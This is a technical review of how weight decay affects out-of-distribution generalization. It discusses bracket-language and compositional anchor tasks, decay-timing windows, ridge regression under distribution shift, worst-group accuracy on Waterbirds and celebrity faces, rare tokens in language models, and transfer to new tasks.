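| 2 | Mostly leaned towards nested | Leaned towards nested more consistently |
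| 3 | Widely varying behavior | More often equal-count |

The first-symbol rule labels a string true if it begins with an opening bracket. Its OOD score is about 55%, because about 55% of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket. These 18 networks can't have used it on ID data, where it labels every true string correctly but only half of the false ones, for a score of 75%. They must have used a better method there and the first-symbol rule on OOD strings.

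Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training. In their account, the network learns to override the rule on ID data, and weight decay removes it. Many one-layer networks that ended with the equal-count rule passed through a stage with about 55% OOD accuracy, which supports the claim that the first-symbol rule comes from early training.

The second part depends on whether the decay is decoupled or an L2 penalty. Training covered one million examples at a learning rate of 0.0001. Even with one example per step, decoupled decay at λ = 0.001 would shrink an unused weight by less than 10%, and by even less with larger batches. An L2 penalty under Adam could remove such weights much faster, because Adam scales up the penalty's effect on weights with tiny gradients. These weights could shrink by nearly 0.0001 per step, so a weight of 0.02 could reach zero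 in about 200 steps.

Changing only the random seed for the starting weights or the data order could also change out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, so comparing a single run with decay to one without would show very little about the effect of decay.

The bracket networks also show that an internal structure can correlate with a rule without causing a network to follow it. Some attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) tracked where a string broke the nesting rule. Among two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% labelled most OOD strings as the nested rule requires. But when Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, networks with the more common type of head followed the nested rule more closely, so the heads had been making them follow it less. Condensation and low stable rank might likewise accompany a general rule without producing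 it.

### When the simpler rule is the intended one

Weight decay made the one-layer networks more consistent, but whether it made them better depends on which rule the developer wanted them to learn. The 30 networks trained without decay averaged about 33% out-of-distribution accuracy when scored by the nested rule and about 67% when scored by the equal-count rule. With decay, the average was close to 0% by the nested rule and 100% by the equal-count rule.

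Decay also favored different rules at different depths. One-layer networks never learned the nested rule, while two-layer networks often did, though usually long after they had mastered the in-distribution data. A rule's simplicity therefore depends on how easily a particular network can represent and learn it. Li and colleagues conclude that regularization promotes systematic rules, but that which rule is simplest depends on the network's settings.

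Weight decay should therefore help on unseen combinations when the network can learn the intended rule and that rule requires smaller weights than the alternatives that fit the same data. The anchor task meets both conditions for a suitable transformer, because four operations replace 14 separate totals. The bracket task doesn't meet them for a one-layer network if the nested rule is the intended one.

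Real tasks also contain exceptions, such as irregular verbs, where the general rule gives the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of exceptions in 2025 by giving some letter pairs false totals. As the number of exceptions grew, networks with small starting weights (γ = 0.8) needed more epochs to fit the data, while networks with larger starting weights (γ = 0.5) needed about the same number. The slower learning could help to find mislabelled examples, but it is a drawback when the exceptions are correct. The researchers acknowledge that complexity control may weaken memorization, and suggest letting the model look up facts in an external store. The test varied only initialization, so it doesn't show whether stronger weight decay has the same effect.

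A developer who knows where two rules disagree can address the problem more directly than with weight decay, by adding training examples that distinguish them. Strings such as ")(" labeled "false" would make the equal-count rule fit the data worse than the nested one. Decay matters most when nobody has identified the disagreement in advance, but then the developer can't check beforehand that decay favors the right rule.

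## When weight decay acts in a compositional task

Zhang and colleagues kept the decay coefficient λ constant throughout each run. Ali used a version of their anchor task to find out when decay has to act, switching it on for only part of training.

In this version, each input is a key, one of 16 symbols, followed by two anchors drawn from a set of eight. Each anchor stands for a fixed random permutation of the 16 keys. The network has to apply the first anchor's permutation to the key, then the second's to the result. Training covers 45 of the 64 ordered anchor pairs with all 16 keys, for 720 examples. The other 19 pairs form the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. There is no in-distribution test because training already includes every key for each training pair.

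A lookup table for the training pairs needs 720 entries, while eight permutations need only 128. The training data also contain enough information to work out missing pairs. For example, if training includes (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d) but not (a, d), then applying (a, c), undoing (b, c) and applying (b, d) gives the same result as (a, d).

Ali trained small two-layer transformers using AdamW with a learning rate η of 0.003 and batches of 128. A run of 20,000 steps goes through the data about 3,600 times, so the setup is closer to the grokking experiments than to language-model training. Most results are averages over three random seeds.

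### Constant decay works in a narrow range

Ali first tested six constant values of λ with six initialization scales. Networks without decay reached 13–17% OOD accuracy, which Ali describes as chance, although guessing among the 16 keys would give about 6%. The best average OOD accuracy was 90%, at λ = 0.001. The table shows separate runs at the initialization scale that gave this result, with eight seeds for each λ. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of a matrix's singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. Like stable rank, it estimates how many directions the matrix uses, here out of 64. Ali measured it for the attention layers' value matrices after 20% of training.

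| λ | OOD accuracy | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 42 |
| 0.0003 | 68% | 38 |
| 0.001 | 93% | 33 |
| 0.003 | 28% | 26 |
| 0.01 | 11% | 22 |

Stronger decay made the networks use fewer directions, but accuracy was highest at intermediate decay strengths. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, low stable rank went along with good OOD accuracy. The runs here show that this relationship can fail when decay is too strong, so a low rank is not enough to show that a network has learned the rule.

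### Moving the window

Ali then applied decay for only 5,000 of 20,000 steps and raised λ to 0.004, so that λ summed over all steps was the same as with a constant 0.001.

| Steps with decay | λ | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% |
| 0–5,000 | 0.004 | 15% |
| 5,000–10,000 | 0.004 | 93% |
| 15,000–20,000 | 0.004 | 74% |
| All | 0.001 | 91% |

Windows starting anywhere from step 2,500 to step 12,500 reached 85–93%. Applying decay for a quarter of the run was therefore enough to match constant decay, as long as it wasn't the first quarter. The paper's introduction gives 15% for the last window too, but its detailed results give 74%. These experiments don't show a narrow critical period, because decay worked at almost any time after the start. It worked somewhat less well at the very end, when the network had no time left to train without it.

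A second experiment kept the sum of λ the same and also varied the length of the window.

| Window | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps at λ = 0.01 | 10% | 85% | 50% |
| 5,000 steps at λ = 0.004 | 15% | 91% | 74% |

The printed algorithm keeps the learning rate constant, so all six schedules have the same total shrinkage. This avoids the problem in the image-classifier experiments, where early decay was also stronger. The results also rank differently here than in those classifiers and in language models, where early windows worked better than late ones.

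To locate the change, Ali moved the start of the 5,000-step window in 100-step increments, with four seeds for each start. Average accuracy rose from 15% for a start at step 0 to 61% at step 100, and reached 93% at step 400. The seeds differed widely at step 100, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Each step uses one batch, so the first 500 steps correspond to 500 batches, not fewer than 40 as Ali writes. By step 400 the network has seen every training example about 70 times and may well have memorized many of them.

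### A deeper network and another optimizer

Ali repeated the comparison with four layers instead of two, and with SGD (learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9) instead of AdamW. The table gives OOD accuracy and its standard deviation over three seeds.

| Decay | Two layers, AdamW | Two layers, SGD | Four layers, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 12% ± 5 | 32% ± 16 | 10% ± 1 |
| Second quarter, or other middle windows for four layers | 94% ± 8 | 99% ± 0.3 | 46–54% ± 24–26 |
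| Constant | 77% ± 27 | 52% ± 27 | 15% ± 10 |

Early windows did badly in all three setups. With four layers, a window in the last quarter reached 43%, about the same as the middle windows. Individual runs varied a lot. Of the nine four-layer runs with a middle window, four reached at least 65% and two stayed below 20%.

The comparison with constant decay is less certain. Constant decay under AdamW scored 77% here but 91% in the first window experiment, apparently with the same settings. The standard deviation of 27 points over three seeds gives a standard error of about 16 points, so one poor run could explain the difference. The middle window's 94% is therefore no real evidence that windows beat constant decay under AdamW.

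The gaps are larger under SGD and with four layers. Ali concludes that constant decay keeps shrinking the useful weights after the network has learned the rule, and that this is more dangerous in deeper networks. But the constant λ of 0.001 came from tests on two-layer networks with AdamW, where the good range was narrow. A fair comparison would tune λ for both constant and windowed decay in each setup.

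### How strong was the decay?

In the printed algorithm, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, as in PyTorch. With η = 0.003 and λ = 0.004, a 5,000-step window would shrink them by only about 6%, which seems far too little to explain the results. The first 100 steps of decay would shrink the weights by just 0.12%, yet average accuracy was 46 points higher when the window started at step 100 instead of step 0. A constant λ of 0.001 would have shrunk the weights by less than 1% by step 3,000, when the participation ratio was already much lower than without decay.

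The results would make more sense if the code applied λ directly, as in the original definition of AdamW, instead of multiplying it by the learning rate. Decay during the window would then have a time scale of 250 steps. The first 100 steps would shrink the weights by a third, and the whole window would remove almost everything left from initialization. Reading the code could settle this, but there doesn't seem to be a public copy.

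The answer matters less for the SGD runs, because with η = 0.1 even the printed update shrinks the weights to 14% of their size over a window. These runs are therefore better evidence that the timing of substantial decay matters, although there are only three per schedule.

### The two-timescale theory

Ali explains the critical window with a simplified model in which two parts compete to fit the data. One part has a separate matrix for each pair of anchors, so it works like a lookup table. The other has two matrices that all pairs share, and is meant to represent the general rule.

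The lookup table learns at a rate σ, which depends on how distinct the keys' internal vectors are. The shared matrices multiply each other, so each one learns slowly while the other is small. Their learning rate in the model is

σγ²/d

where γ is the initialization scale and d is the length of the internal vectors. With γ = 0.8 and d = 64, the lookup table learns 100 times as fast as the shared part.

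The theory then distinguishes three periods. Before the lookup table has formed, decay shrinks both parts equally and makes no lasting difference. Once it has formed, hardly any training error is left for the shared part to learn from. Decay shrinks the table and brings some error back, which lets the shared part grow. If decay starts too late, the network already relies on the lookup table and decay can no longer change that. Ali estimates that the useful period starts around step 200–500 and ends around step 12,000–15,000.

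The theory does not explain why a few hundred extra steps of decay at the start would cancel the benefit of the next 4,500, even though the estimated start seems to match the sharp change between steps 0 and 400. The theory's claim that early decay has no effect covers only windows that end before about step 500. The window that failed lasted until step 5,000, so at least 90% of it fell within the period when decay should work.

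The estimated end of the period, step 12,000–15,000, doesn't fit the results either. Decay that began at step 15,000 should have had no effect, but it raised accuracy to 74%. The estimate also disagrees with the formula, which puts the end at step 20,000–50,000, 100 times later than the start, because the rate is 100 times slower.

SGD should be the fairest test, since the theory assumes gradient descent with small steps. The shared part should be half grown after

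d·ln 2/(ηγ²σ)

steps. With η = 0.1 and the value of 0.27 that Ali uses for σ elsewhere, this is about 2,600 steps, and momentum would make it shorter. A window starting at step 5,000 would therefore come too late. In fact it gave 99%, the best result of all.

A more basic problem is that the simplified model's shared part can't represent the rule that the real networks learned. It multiplies the key by the same matrix for every pair of anchors, then by a single number that depends on the pair. Changing that number can strengthen, weaken or reverse the output, but it can't turn one permutation into another. The speed at which the shared part grows is therefore weak evidence of when the real networks learn the rule.

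### Does decay in the first steps do harm?

A comparison of two decay windows suggests that decay in the first quarter of training does harm, although Ali writes that it "does literally nothing" because the accuracy is the same as without decay. Decay from step 0 to 5,000 gave 15% accuracy, while decay from step 400 to 5,400 gave 93%. The two windows share 4,600 steps. The second also covers steps 5,000–5,400, but those steps can't be essential, because windows that began later also worked. Decay in the first 400 steps therefore probably prevented the later decay from helping.

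Strength must also affect whether early decay does harm. A constant λ of 0.001 also acts from the first step, yet it gave about 90% in most of the experiments. A constant λ of 0.003 gave only 28%. All the early windows used at least 0.004, so a weaker one might have worked.

One possible explanation is that strong decay at the start keeps the network from fitting the data at all. Consider an output that is the product of three weights of equal size a, with a target of 1. Under plain gradient descent, the data push each weight up with a force of

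a²(1 − a³)

while decay pulls it down with a force of λa. With λ = 0.4, weights that start at 0.3 shrink to zero, but weights that start at 0.6 grow and settle near 0.79. The same decay can thus wipe out a network that has learned nothing yet and leave a trained one largely intact.

If this happened in the early window, the network would have restarted from very small weights at step 5,000 and trained without decay from then on. It would then have memorized the training pairs, as the other networks without decay did. If so, training accuracy should be low during the early window and recover after it. Another useful test would compare decay from step 0 to 5,400 with decay from step 400 to 5,400, which differ only in the first 400 steps.

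In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), from the group that introduced the anchor task, propose that decay has its useful effect after the network has fitted the data. They analyzed two-layer networks with large starting weights, which fit their data before decay has had much effect. But decay keeps the fit from becoming perfect, as in the grokking theory of Pracher and colleagues, and the remaining error grows as decay shrinks the weights. With λ = 0.001, the unfitted share of a pattern rises from 0.1% to 2% when the strength of the network's response to it falls from 1 to 0.05. This error pulls the neurons towards a few shared directions, a process called condensation. In one example with 200 neurons and four data points, the neurons condensed with decay but not without it. With decay, training loss reached its minimum at step 447, the neurons' strengths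 settled around step 16,000, and the neurons had formed tight groups by step 80,000.

Xu and colleagues also trained two transformers on the original, additive anchor task from identical starting weights, one without decay and one with λ = 0.8. Decay shrank the query and key matrices, lined up their rows, and substantially raised accuracy on the two missing pairs. Each setting had only one run. Because decay acted throughout training, the experiment doesn't test timing.

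Their account fits the success of Ali's late windows better than the two-timescale theory does, because it allows that decay can still help after the network has fitted the lookup table. But it doesn't explain why the early window failed, since that window also continued long after a network would normally have fitted the data.

The learning-rate schedule might explain why decay from the start did no obvious harm in the additive task. Xu and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold over the first 40 of 400 epochs. If their software multiplies λ by the learning rate, decay was weakest at the start. Ali's algorithm has no such warmup, and adding one might remove the need to delay decay.

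### Initialization scales with opposite meanings

Ali disputes the advice of Zhang and colleagues to use small starting weights. Both papers call their initialization setting γ, but a larger γ means larger starting weights in Ali's paper and smaller ones in Zhang and colleagues' paper. For a layer with d inputs, Ali sets the standard deviation of the starting weights to γ/√d, while Zhang and colleagues set it to d^(−γ).

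The table converts three of the scales that Ali tested with 12 seeds each and a 5,000-step window placed where decay worked well. The conversion assumes 64 inputs.

| Ali's γ | Standard deviation | Zhang's γ | Runs above 50% OOD accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.67 | 8 of 12 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 0.088 | 0.59 | 12 of 12 | 85% |
| 1.1 | 0.138 | 0.48 | 12 of 12 | 97% |

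Larger starting weights clearly worked better in this range. But Zhang and colleagues illustrated their third phase, with good OOD accuracy, at a γ of 0.8. This corresponds to about 0.29 on Ali's scale, well below the smallest value in the 12-seed runs. The tasks, network widths and training lengths also differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They show that a transformer can learn a compositional rule from starting weights of ordinary size if decay is well chosen.

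The four failures at Ali's γ of 0.5 may have needed more training. Ali rejects this explanation because the theory's half-growth time comes to about 640 steps, far less than the 20,000 in each run. But the theory requires dividing that figure by the learning rate of 0.003, which gives about 210,000 steps. The formula is also unreliable for AdamW, so longer runs would be a better test.

Ali also claims that the useful window begins earlier when the starting weights are larger. The evidence is weak, because the search at 100-step intervals covered only γ = 0.8. At the other scales, the first two windows started at steps 0 and 2,500, too far apart to show whether the change near step 400 shifted.

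### Modular addition and SCAN

To see whether the timing of weight decay matters in grokking, Ali trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 67, using 40% of the pairs for training. With constant decay, the network reached 95% test accuracy around step 700. With decay only between 10% and 60% of the run, it took about 3,500 steps to reach the same accuracy. Ali concludes that the critical window doesn't carry over to modular addition.

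But the windowed run started decay late by design. If it lasted 15,000 or 20,000 steps, like the runs on the anchor task, decay began at step 1,500 or 2,000, after the network with constant decay had generalized, so some delay was inevitable. Both networks ended near 100%, which matches the main result on the anchor task, where a window in the middle did as well as constant decay. This test didn't include the schedule that failed there, which applied strong decay from the start and stopped it after a quarter of the run.

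Starting weight decay late can also add to the delay by letting the weights grow. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that the weight norm rises while a network memorizes modular addition and then falls under decay. When they held the norm at a fixed value throughout training, the time to generalize grew exponentially with that value. In their main setup, a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time. Rescaling the weights only once changed the time by at most about 15%, because training soon brought the norm back to its usual path.

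The best constant λ in Ali's test was 0.01, the lowest of five values up to 3. In the earlier λ sweep by Truong and colleagues, no network generalized at λ = 0.01, and even λ = 1 took about 2,100 steps to generalize. Their task and learning rate differed somewhat, but such a large gap is another sign that Ali's code may apply λ without multiplying it by the learning rate. But if it did, a λ of 1 would set the weights to zero at every step and a λ of 3 would reverse their signs, so those values would have been strange choices.

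The last test used the command-translation task SCAN. In the version that Ali chose, "jump" appears only by itself in training, and the test uses it in longer commands such as "jump twice". Ali compared no decay, decay in an early or a middle window, and constant decay over 12,000 steps. No network translated any test command completely correctly. Networks got 49% of individual symbols right without decay and 55–57% with any of the three schedules. Decay reduced overfitting here, and its timing made little difference.

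Ali argues that the timing of weight decay can't determine whether a network memorizes or learns a rule unless the network can do both. That is reasonable, but a test in which every network fails can't confirm it. Zhang and colleagues got better results on SCAN with small starting weights and strong decay, but they used a larger network and held out "turn left" instead of "jump". The "turn left" version is easier because the action for turning left also occurs in other training commands, such as "walk left", while the jump action occurs only on its own. It would therefore be a better test of timing.

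## When weight decay helps or hurts on shifted data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data can contain unseen combinations of familiar parts, familiar features in different proportions, or features whose connection with the right answer has changed. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, shows how the last two changes affect the best decay coefficient λ.

Suppose a model predicts a number from two independent features that each have variance 1 in the training data. Their true weights are 1 and 0.1. The labels contain noise with variance σ², there are n training examples, and σ²/n is 0.01. Without a penalty, the estimate of each weight has an error with variance of about 0.01. The penalty divides each estimate by 1 + λ, so for a true weight β the expected squared error is

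(λ²β² + σ²/n)/(1 + λ)²

Again, the first part measures underfitting and the second overfitting. Their sum is smallest at

λ = (σ²/n)/β²

This gives 0.01 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The two features have to share one λ, and the best compromise depends on how much each feature matters in the test data. If their test variances are t₁ and t₂, the test error is t₁ times the first weight's error plus t₂ times the second's, and the best shared value is

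λ = (σ²/n)(t₁ + t₂)/(t₁β₁² + t₂β₂²)

The table leaves out the noise in the test labels, which no model can predict.

| Test variances (t₁, t₂) | Best λ | Error at λ = 0.02 | Error at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (no shift) | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.121 |
| 1, 100 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 100, 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 11.6 |

A shift that enlarges the weak feature raises the best λ 25-fold, because most of the test error then comes from noise in a learned weight whose true value is small. A shift that enlarges the strong feature halves the best λ. If both true weights had the same size, t₁ and t₂ would cancel, so neither shift would change the best λ.

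Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a general formula for the error under such shifts for a family of models that includes very wide neural networks in a certain limit. The formula contains an "overlap matrix" that measures how strongly each pattern varies in the test data compared with the training data. In the example above, its diagonal entries are t₁ and t₂. Canatar and colleagues applied the formula to 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines and searched for ways to reweight the test images. Some reweightings raised the error and others lowered it, and experiments with trained networks agreed with the formula.

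### When the best coefficient is negative

In the example, λ always has to lie between 0.01 and 1, whatever the test variances are. This changes if the connection between a feature and the answer changes too. Suppose the first feature has a true weight of 1 in the training data and β′ in the test data. The best λ for that feature is then

λ = 1.01/β′ − 1

If β′ is 0.5, the best λ is about 1, a hundred times the best value without a shift. If β′ is zero or negative, the feature is useless or misleading on the new data, so more decay is always better. If β′ is 1.2, the best λ is −0.16, which makes the learned weight larger than the one that best fits the training data.

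Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, worked out when the best λ is positive or negative. They distinguish covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, from regression shift, in which the relationship between inputs and answers changes. With fewer features than training examples, covariate shift alone never makes the best λ negative, but regression shift can. With more features than examples, either kind of shift can make it negative, even if the training inputs vary equally in all directions.

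A negative λ can help when there are many features because the model already shrinks its weights without any penalty. With 200 equally varying features and 100 examples, the smallest weights that fit the data recover on average only half of each true weight. By the formula of Canatar and colleagues, lowering λ from 0 to −0.12 raises this share to 58% but makes the fitted weights noisier. If the noise variance equals the sum of the squared true weights, the change raises the error on in-distribution (ID) data from 1.5 to 2.7, in units of that sum. With the same noise and units, the error falls from 0.26 to 0.19 if all the variation in the test data lies in the direction of the true weights, because the extra noise is mostly in directions in which the test data don't vary.

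Patil and colleagues also proved that, with the best λ for the shifted data, the error never rises as the number of examples per feature grows. With a badly chosen λ, it can rise. Their results hold in the limit of many features and examples and require few assumptions about the data. In practice, finding the best λ requires knowledge of the shifted data, which an ID validation set doesn't provide.

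### Minority groups

The background in bird photographs is a realistic example of a feature that stops working when the data shift. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear on water, so a network can classify most training images correctly from the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In a second task, networks decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. Most blond people in the data are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show a blond man.

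The researchers reported each network's accuracy on the group where it was lowest, which is also its accuracy on a test set containing only that group. They compared ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group and needs group labels during training. They trained ResNet50 image classifiers with a default λ of 0.0001 and, for strong decay, raised it to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on the celebrity faces.

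| Worst-group test accuracy | Default λ | Strong L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 60.0% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| Celebrity faces, ordinary training | 41.1% | 37.8% |
| Celebrity faces, group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% |

The strong penalty hurt ordinary training and helped group DRO. With the default λ, every network fit its training data almost perfectly, including the smallest groups. The loss was then close to zero for all groups, so it made little difference which group the objective weighted most. The strong penalty made a perfect fit impossible, so the objective affected which groups had the most errors. Misclassifying every waterbird on land lowers average training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, and ordinary training concentrated errors in that group. Group DRO kept worst-group training accuracy above 93% on both tasks.

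With ordinary training on the celebrity faces, the strong penalty raised average test accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered accuracy on the worst group, blond men, by 3.3 points. Choosing λ by average accuracy would therefore have favored the model that was worse for that group.

The benefit isn't specific to weight decay. Stopping group DRO early gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than the strong penalty, reaching 86.0% and 88.3% on the two image datasets. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, early stopping also helped group DRO, but a stronger L2 penalty made no difference or did harm. The benefit seems to come from preventing the network from memorizing the minority examples.

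### Why a small norm can favor the background

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different widths with reweighting, which gives each group the same total weight in the loss. On the celebrity faces, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while the widest networks, which fit the training data perfectly, had errors above 60%. Stronger regularization lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but somewhat raised their average error. It hardly affected small models.

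Their explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that memorize few examples. They illustrated this with 3,000 artificial examples, each containing a noisy "core" signal about the label and a much clearer signal about a spurious attribute that matched the label in 90% of the examples. A model that relies on the attribute gets the other 10% wrong and has to memorize those 300 examples. Because the core signal is so noisy, even the best model relying on it alone would get about 16% wrong and have to memorize more examples, roughly 480.

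If memorizing an example takes extra weight, a mild preference for small weights pushes a network towards the wrong rule here. Strong decay changes the comparison because it keeps the weights too small to memorize the examples that either rule gets wrong. With reweighting, a model that uses only the attribute has an error of 50%, because it gets half of the weighted data wrong, while a model that uses the core signal still has an error of 16%. Without reweighting, the errors are 10% and 16%, so using the attribute gives the lower error. This matches the pattern in the bird and face experiments, although real networks can combine both signals.

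The explanation also implies that balanced data should remove the problem, because the attribute would then be wrong for 1,500 examples. In the experiments, large models had lower worst-group errors than small ones when the groups were the same size.

A later comparison looks more favorable to decay in ordinary training. In *Elastic Representation*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the Hyperball group) penalized only the last layer's weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.9% with this penalty and 70.0% without it. The penalty didn't help on the celebrity faces, where accuracy was 44.8% with it and 45.0% without it.

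The Waterbirds gain is weaker evidence than it appears. The baseline numbers come from other papers, and average accuracy was 89.7% with the penalty, compared with 97.1% without it. For each run, the researchers also used group labels in the validation data to choose the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy. A penalty on one layer is much less likely to prevent memorization than a strong penalty on every layer, so the result doesn't contradict the 21.3% in the earlier study.

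Their own method, ElRep, penalizes the features that enter the last layer rather than that layer's weights. With ordinary training, it reached 79.8% on Waterbirds and 52.6% on the celebrity faces. Combined with group DRO, it reached 88.8% and 91.4%. For the faces, changing the training objective still mattered far more than changing the penalty.

### Rare words

Language models have minority groups too, since most tokens in their vocabularies are rare. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. They computed the usual average loss, which common tokens dominate because every occurrence counts equally. They also computed a token-balanced loss, which averages over each token's occurrences and then over the vocabulary, so a rare name counts as much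 as "the".

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training loss | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| Token-balanced training loss | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.163 |

Raising the weight decay strength λ from 0 to 1 increased the average loss by 0.017 nats and the token-balanced loss by 0.097 nats. If a model moved from general text to text full of rare terms, its loss would shift from the average loss towards the token-balanced loss. At the common λ of 0.1, the token-balanced loss rose by only 0.004 nats.

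A simple model explains why rare tokens suffer first. Suppose a token makes up k of N training examples, and the network has to learn both an output vector for the token and a feature vector for each of the k examples. The data reward a larger score for the token in proportion to k/N. The cheapest way to produce that score costs roughly λ√k, because an L2 penalty on two factors acts as an L1 penalty on their product. The network therefore ignores the token entirely if k is below about

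λ²N²

With a million examples and λ = 0.00001, the model ignores tokens that occur fewer than about 100 times. Doubling λ raises this threshold to 400. Pinto and colleagues rely on a full version of this theory by Dang and colleagues. The theory treats the features as free parameters and penalizes them directly, whereas real weight decay acts on the weights that produce them, so the threshold doesn't apply to real models.

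A more serious limitation is that all of these losses were measured on training data. An average loss of 0.051 nats means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 95%, which is possible only because it has memorized the reviews. Training used 640,000 sequences from 25,000 reviews, or about 26 passes if each review gives one sequence. A higher loss on rare tokens may therefore mean only that the model memorized fewer of them. Accuracy averaged over tokens also barely changed, from 98.80% to 98.71%. The results show that decay affects rare tokens more than common ones and that this difference is hard to see in the averages. Testing whether decay makes a model worse at using rare words in new text would require the same comparison on held-out reviews.

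### Features that a new task needs

Decay can also remove information that is useless for the original task but useful for another. Zhang and Bottou (2023), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) or CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). They then froze each network and trained only a new last layer, without weight decay, on the other data set. This method, called linear probing, measures how much useful information a simple classifier can extract from the existing features.

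| Training task | Test task | No decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.9% | 75.9% |

In both cases, decay improved accuracy on the original task and reduced it on the new one. Decay reduced new-task accuracy by 20.5 percentage points when the network moved from ten classes to a hundred, but by only 3 points in the other direction. This difference makes sense if decay removes features that the training task doesn't need. Telling a hundred classes apart requires many features, most of which also help with ten. A network that only has to separate classes such as cats and trucks doesn't need the details that distinguish a maple from an oak, so decay could remove them.

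Zhang and Bottou argue that weight decay tends to destroy redundant features, meaning those that add nothing to what the others already provide. In a simple linear model, however, an L2 penalty keeps both of two features that are identical in the training data. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between them gives a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while putting it all on one gives a penalty of 1.

In a deep network, by contrast, a feature's influence is a product of weights from several layers. With four layers, the smallest possible penalty grows as the square root of the influence, so splitting the influence equally between two features makes the penalty 1.41 times as large as it would be with one. Decay on all layers can therefore remove a duplicate feature that decay on the last layer alone would preserve. If the two features stop matching in the new data, the network may have kept the one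 that no longer predicts the label.

The exact strength of the decay is unclear because the paper's results table lists λ = 0.0005, but the appendix gives 0.00004. With SGD, momentum of 0.9 and the paper's learning-rate schedule, the first value would shrink the starting weights to practically nothing, while the second would leave them at about 21% of their original size. The experiments also compare only training with and without decay, so they can't rule out that a weaker penalty would have kept most of the ID gain and lost less on the new task.

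Combining the features of several networks can recover features that a single network lacks. Zhang and Bottou trained ten networks on ImageNet with the usual weight decay, changing only the random seed, and joined their features. A linear classifier for iNaturalist, a data set of plant and animal species, reached 49.7% accuracy with the joined features, compared with 37.9% with those of a single network. On ImageNet itself, accuracy rose by less than 3 points. The ten networks had apparently kept different features, although they all did about equally well on ImageNet.

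### Stronger decay before fine-tuning

Experiments on language models suggest the opposite. Han and colleagues pretrained models with different values of λ and then fine-tuned all their weights on new tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows which of these values gave the lowest validation loss after pretraining and which gave the best average performance on six reasoning data sets after fine-tuning.

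| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best λ after fine-tuning was never lower than the best λ for pretraining, and in four of the five cases it was higher. The clearest conflict is in the last row, where pretraining losses were 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 nats for λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, yet the models trained with λ = 0.3 and 1.0 did better after fine-tuning. The gap of about 0.1 nats between the lowest and highest losses is large compared with the effects of most decay schedules, so pretraining loss can be a poor guide to which model will adapt best.

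Models pretrained with stronger decay consistently did better even when the researchers varied the fine-tuning settings. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on two of the data sets with three learning rates, three batch sizes and three fine-tuning values of λ, for 216 runs in total. In a smaller test, stronger decay during pretraining also helped at each of three pretraining learning rates.

Stronger decay also had drawbacks. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo-2 models trained on 140 tokens per parameter scored 61% on a set of general benchmarks with λ = 0.1, 60% with 0.3 and 56% with 1.0. Models that learned new tasks better also sometimes forgot more of their earlier abilities. The experiments compared only a few values of λ for the 4-billion-parameter model and the long OLMo-2 runs.

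### Why the two transfer results disagree

One difference is that Han and colleagues retrained the whole network, while Zhang and Bottou froze it. Fine-tuning can rebuild a feature that pretraining removed, so a shortage of features matters much less after fine-tuning. In the ImageNet experiment, joining ten networks gained nearly 12 points on iNaturalist with frozen features, but only 0.2 points with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

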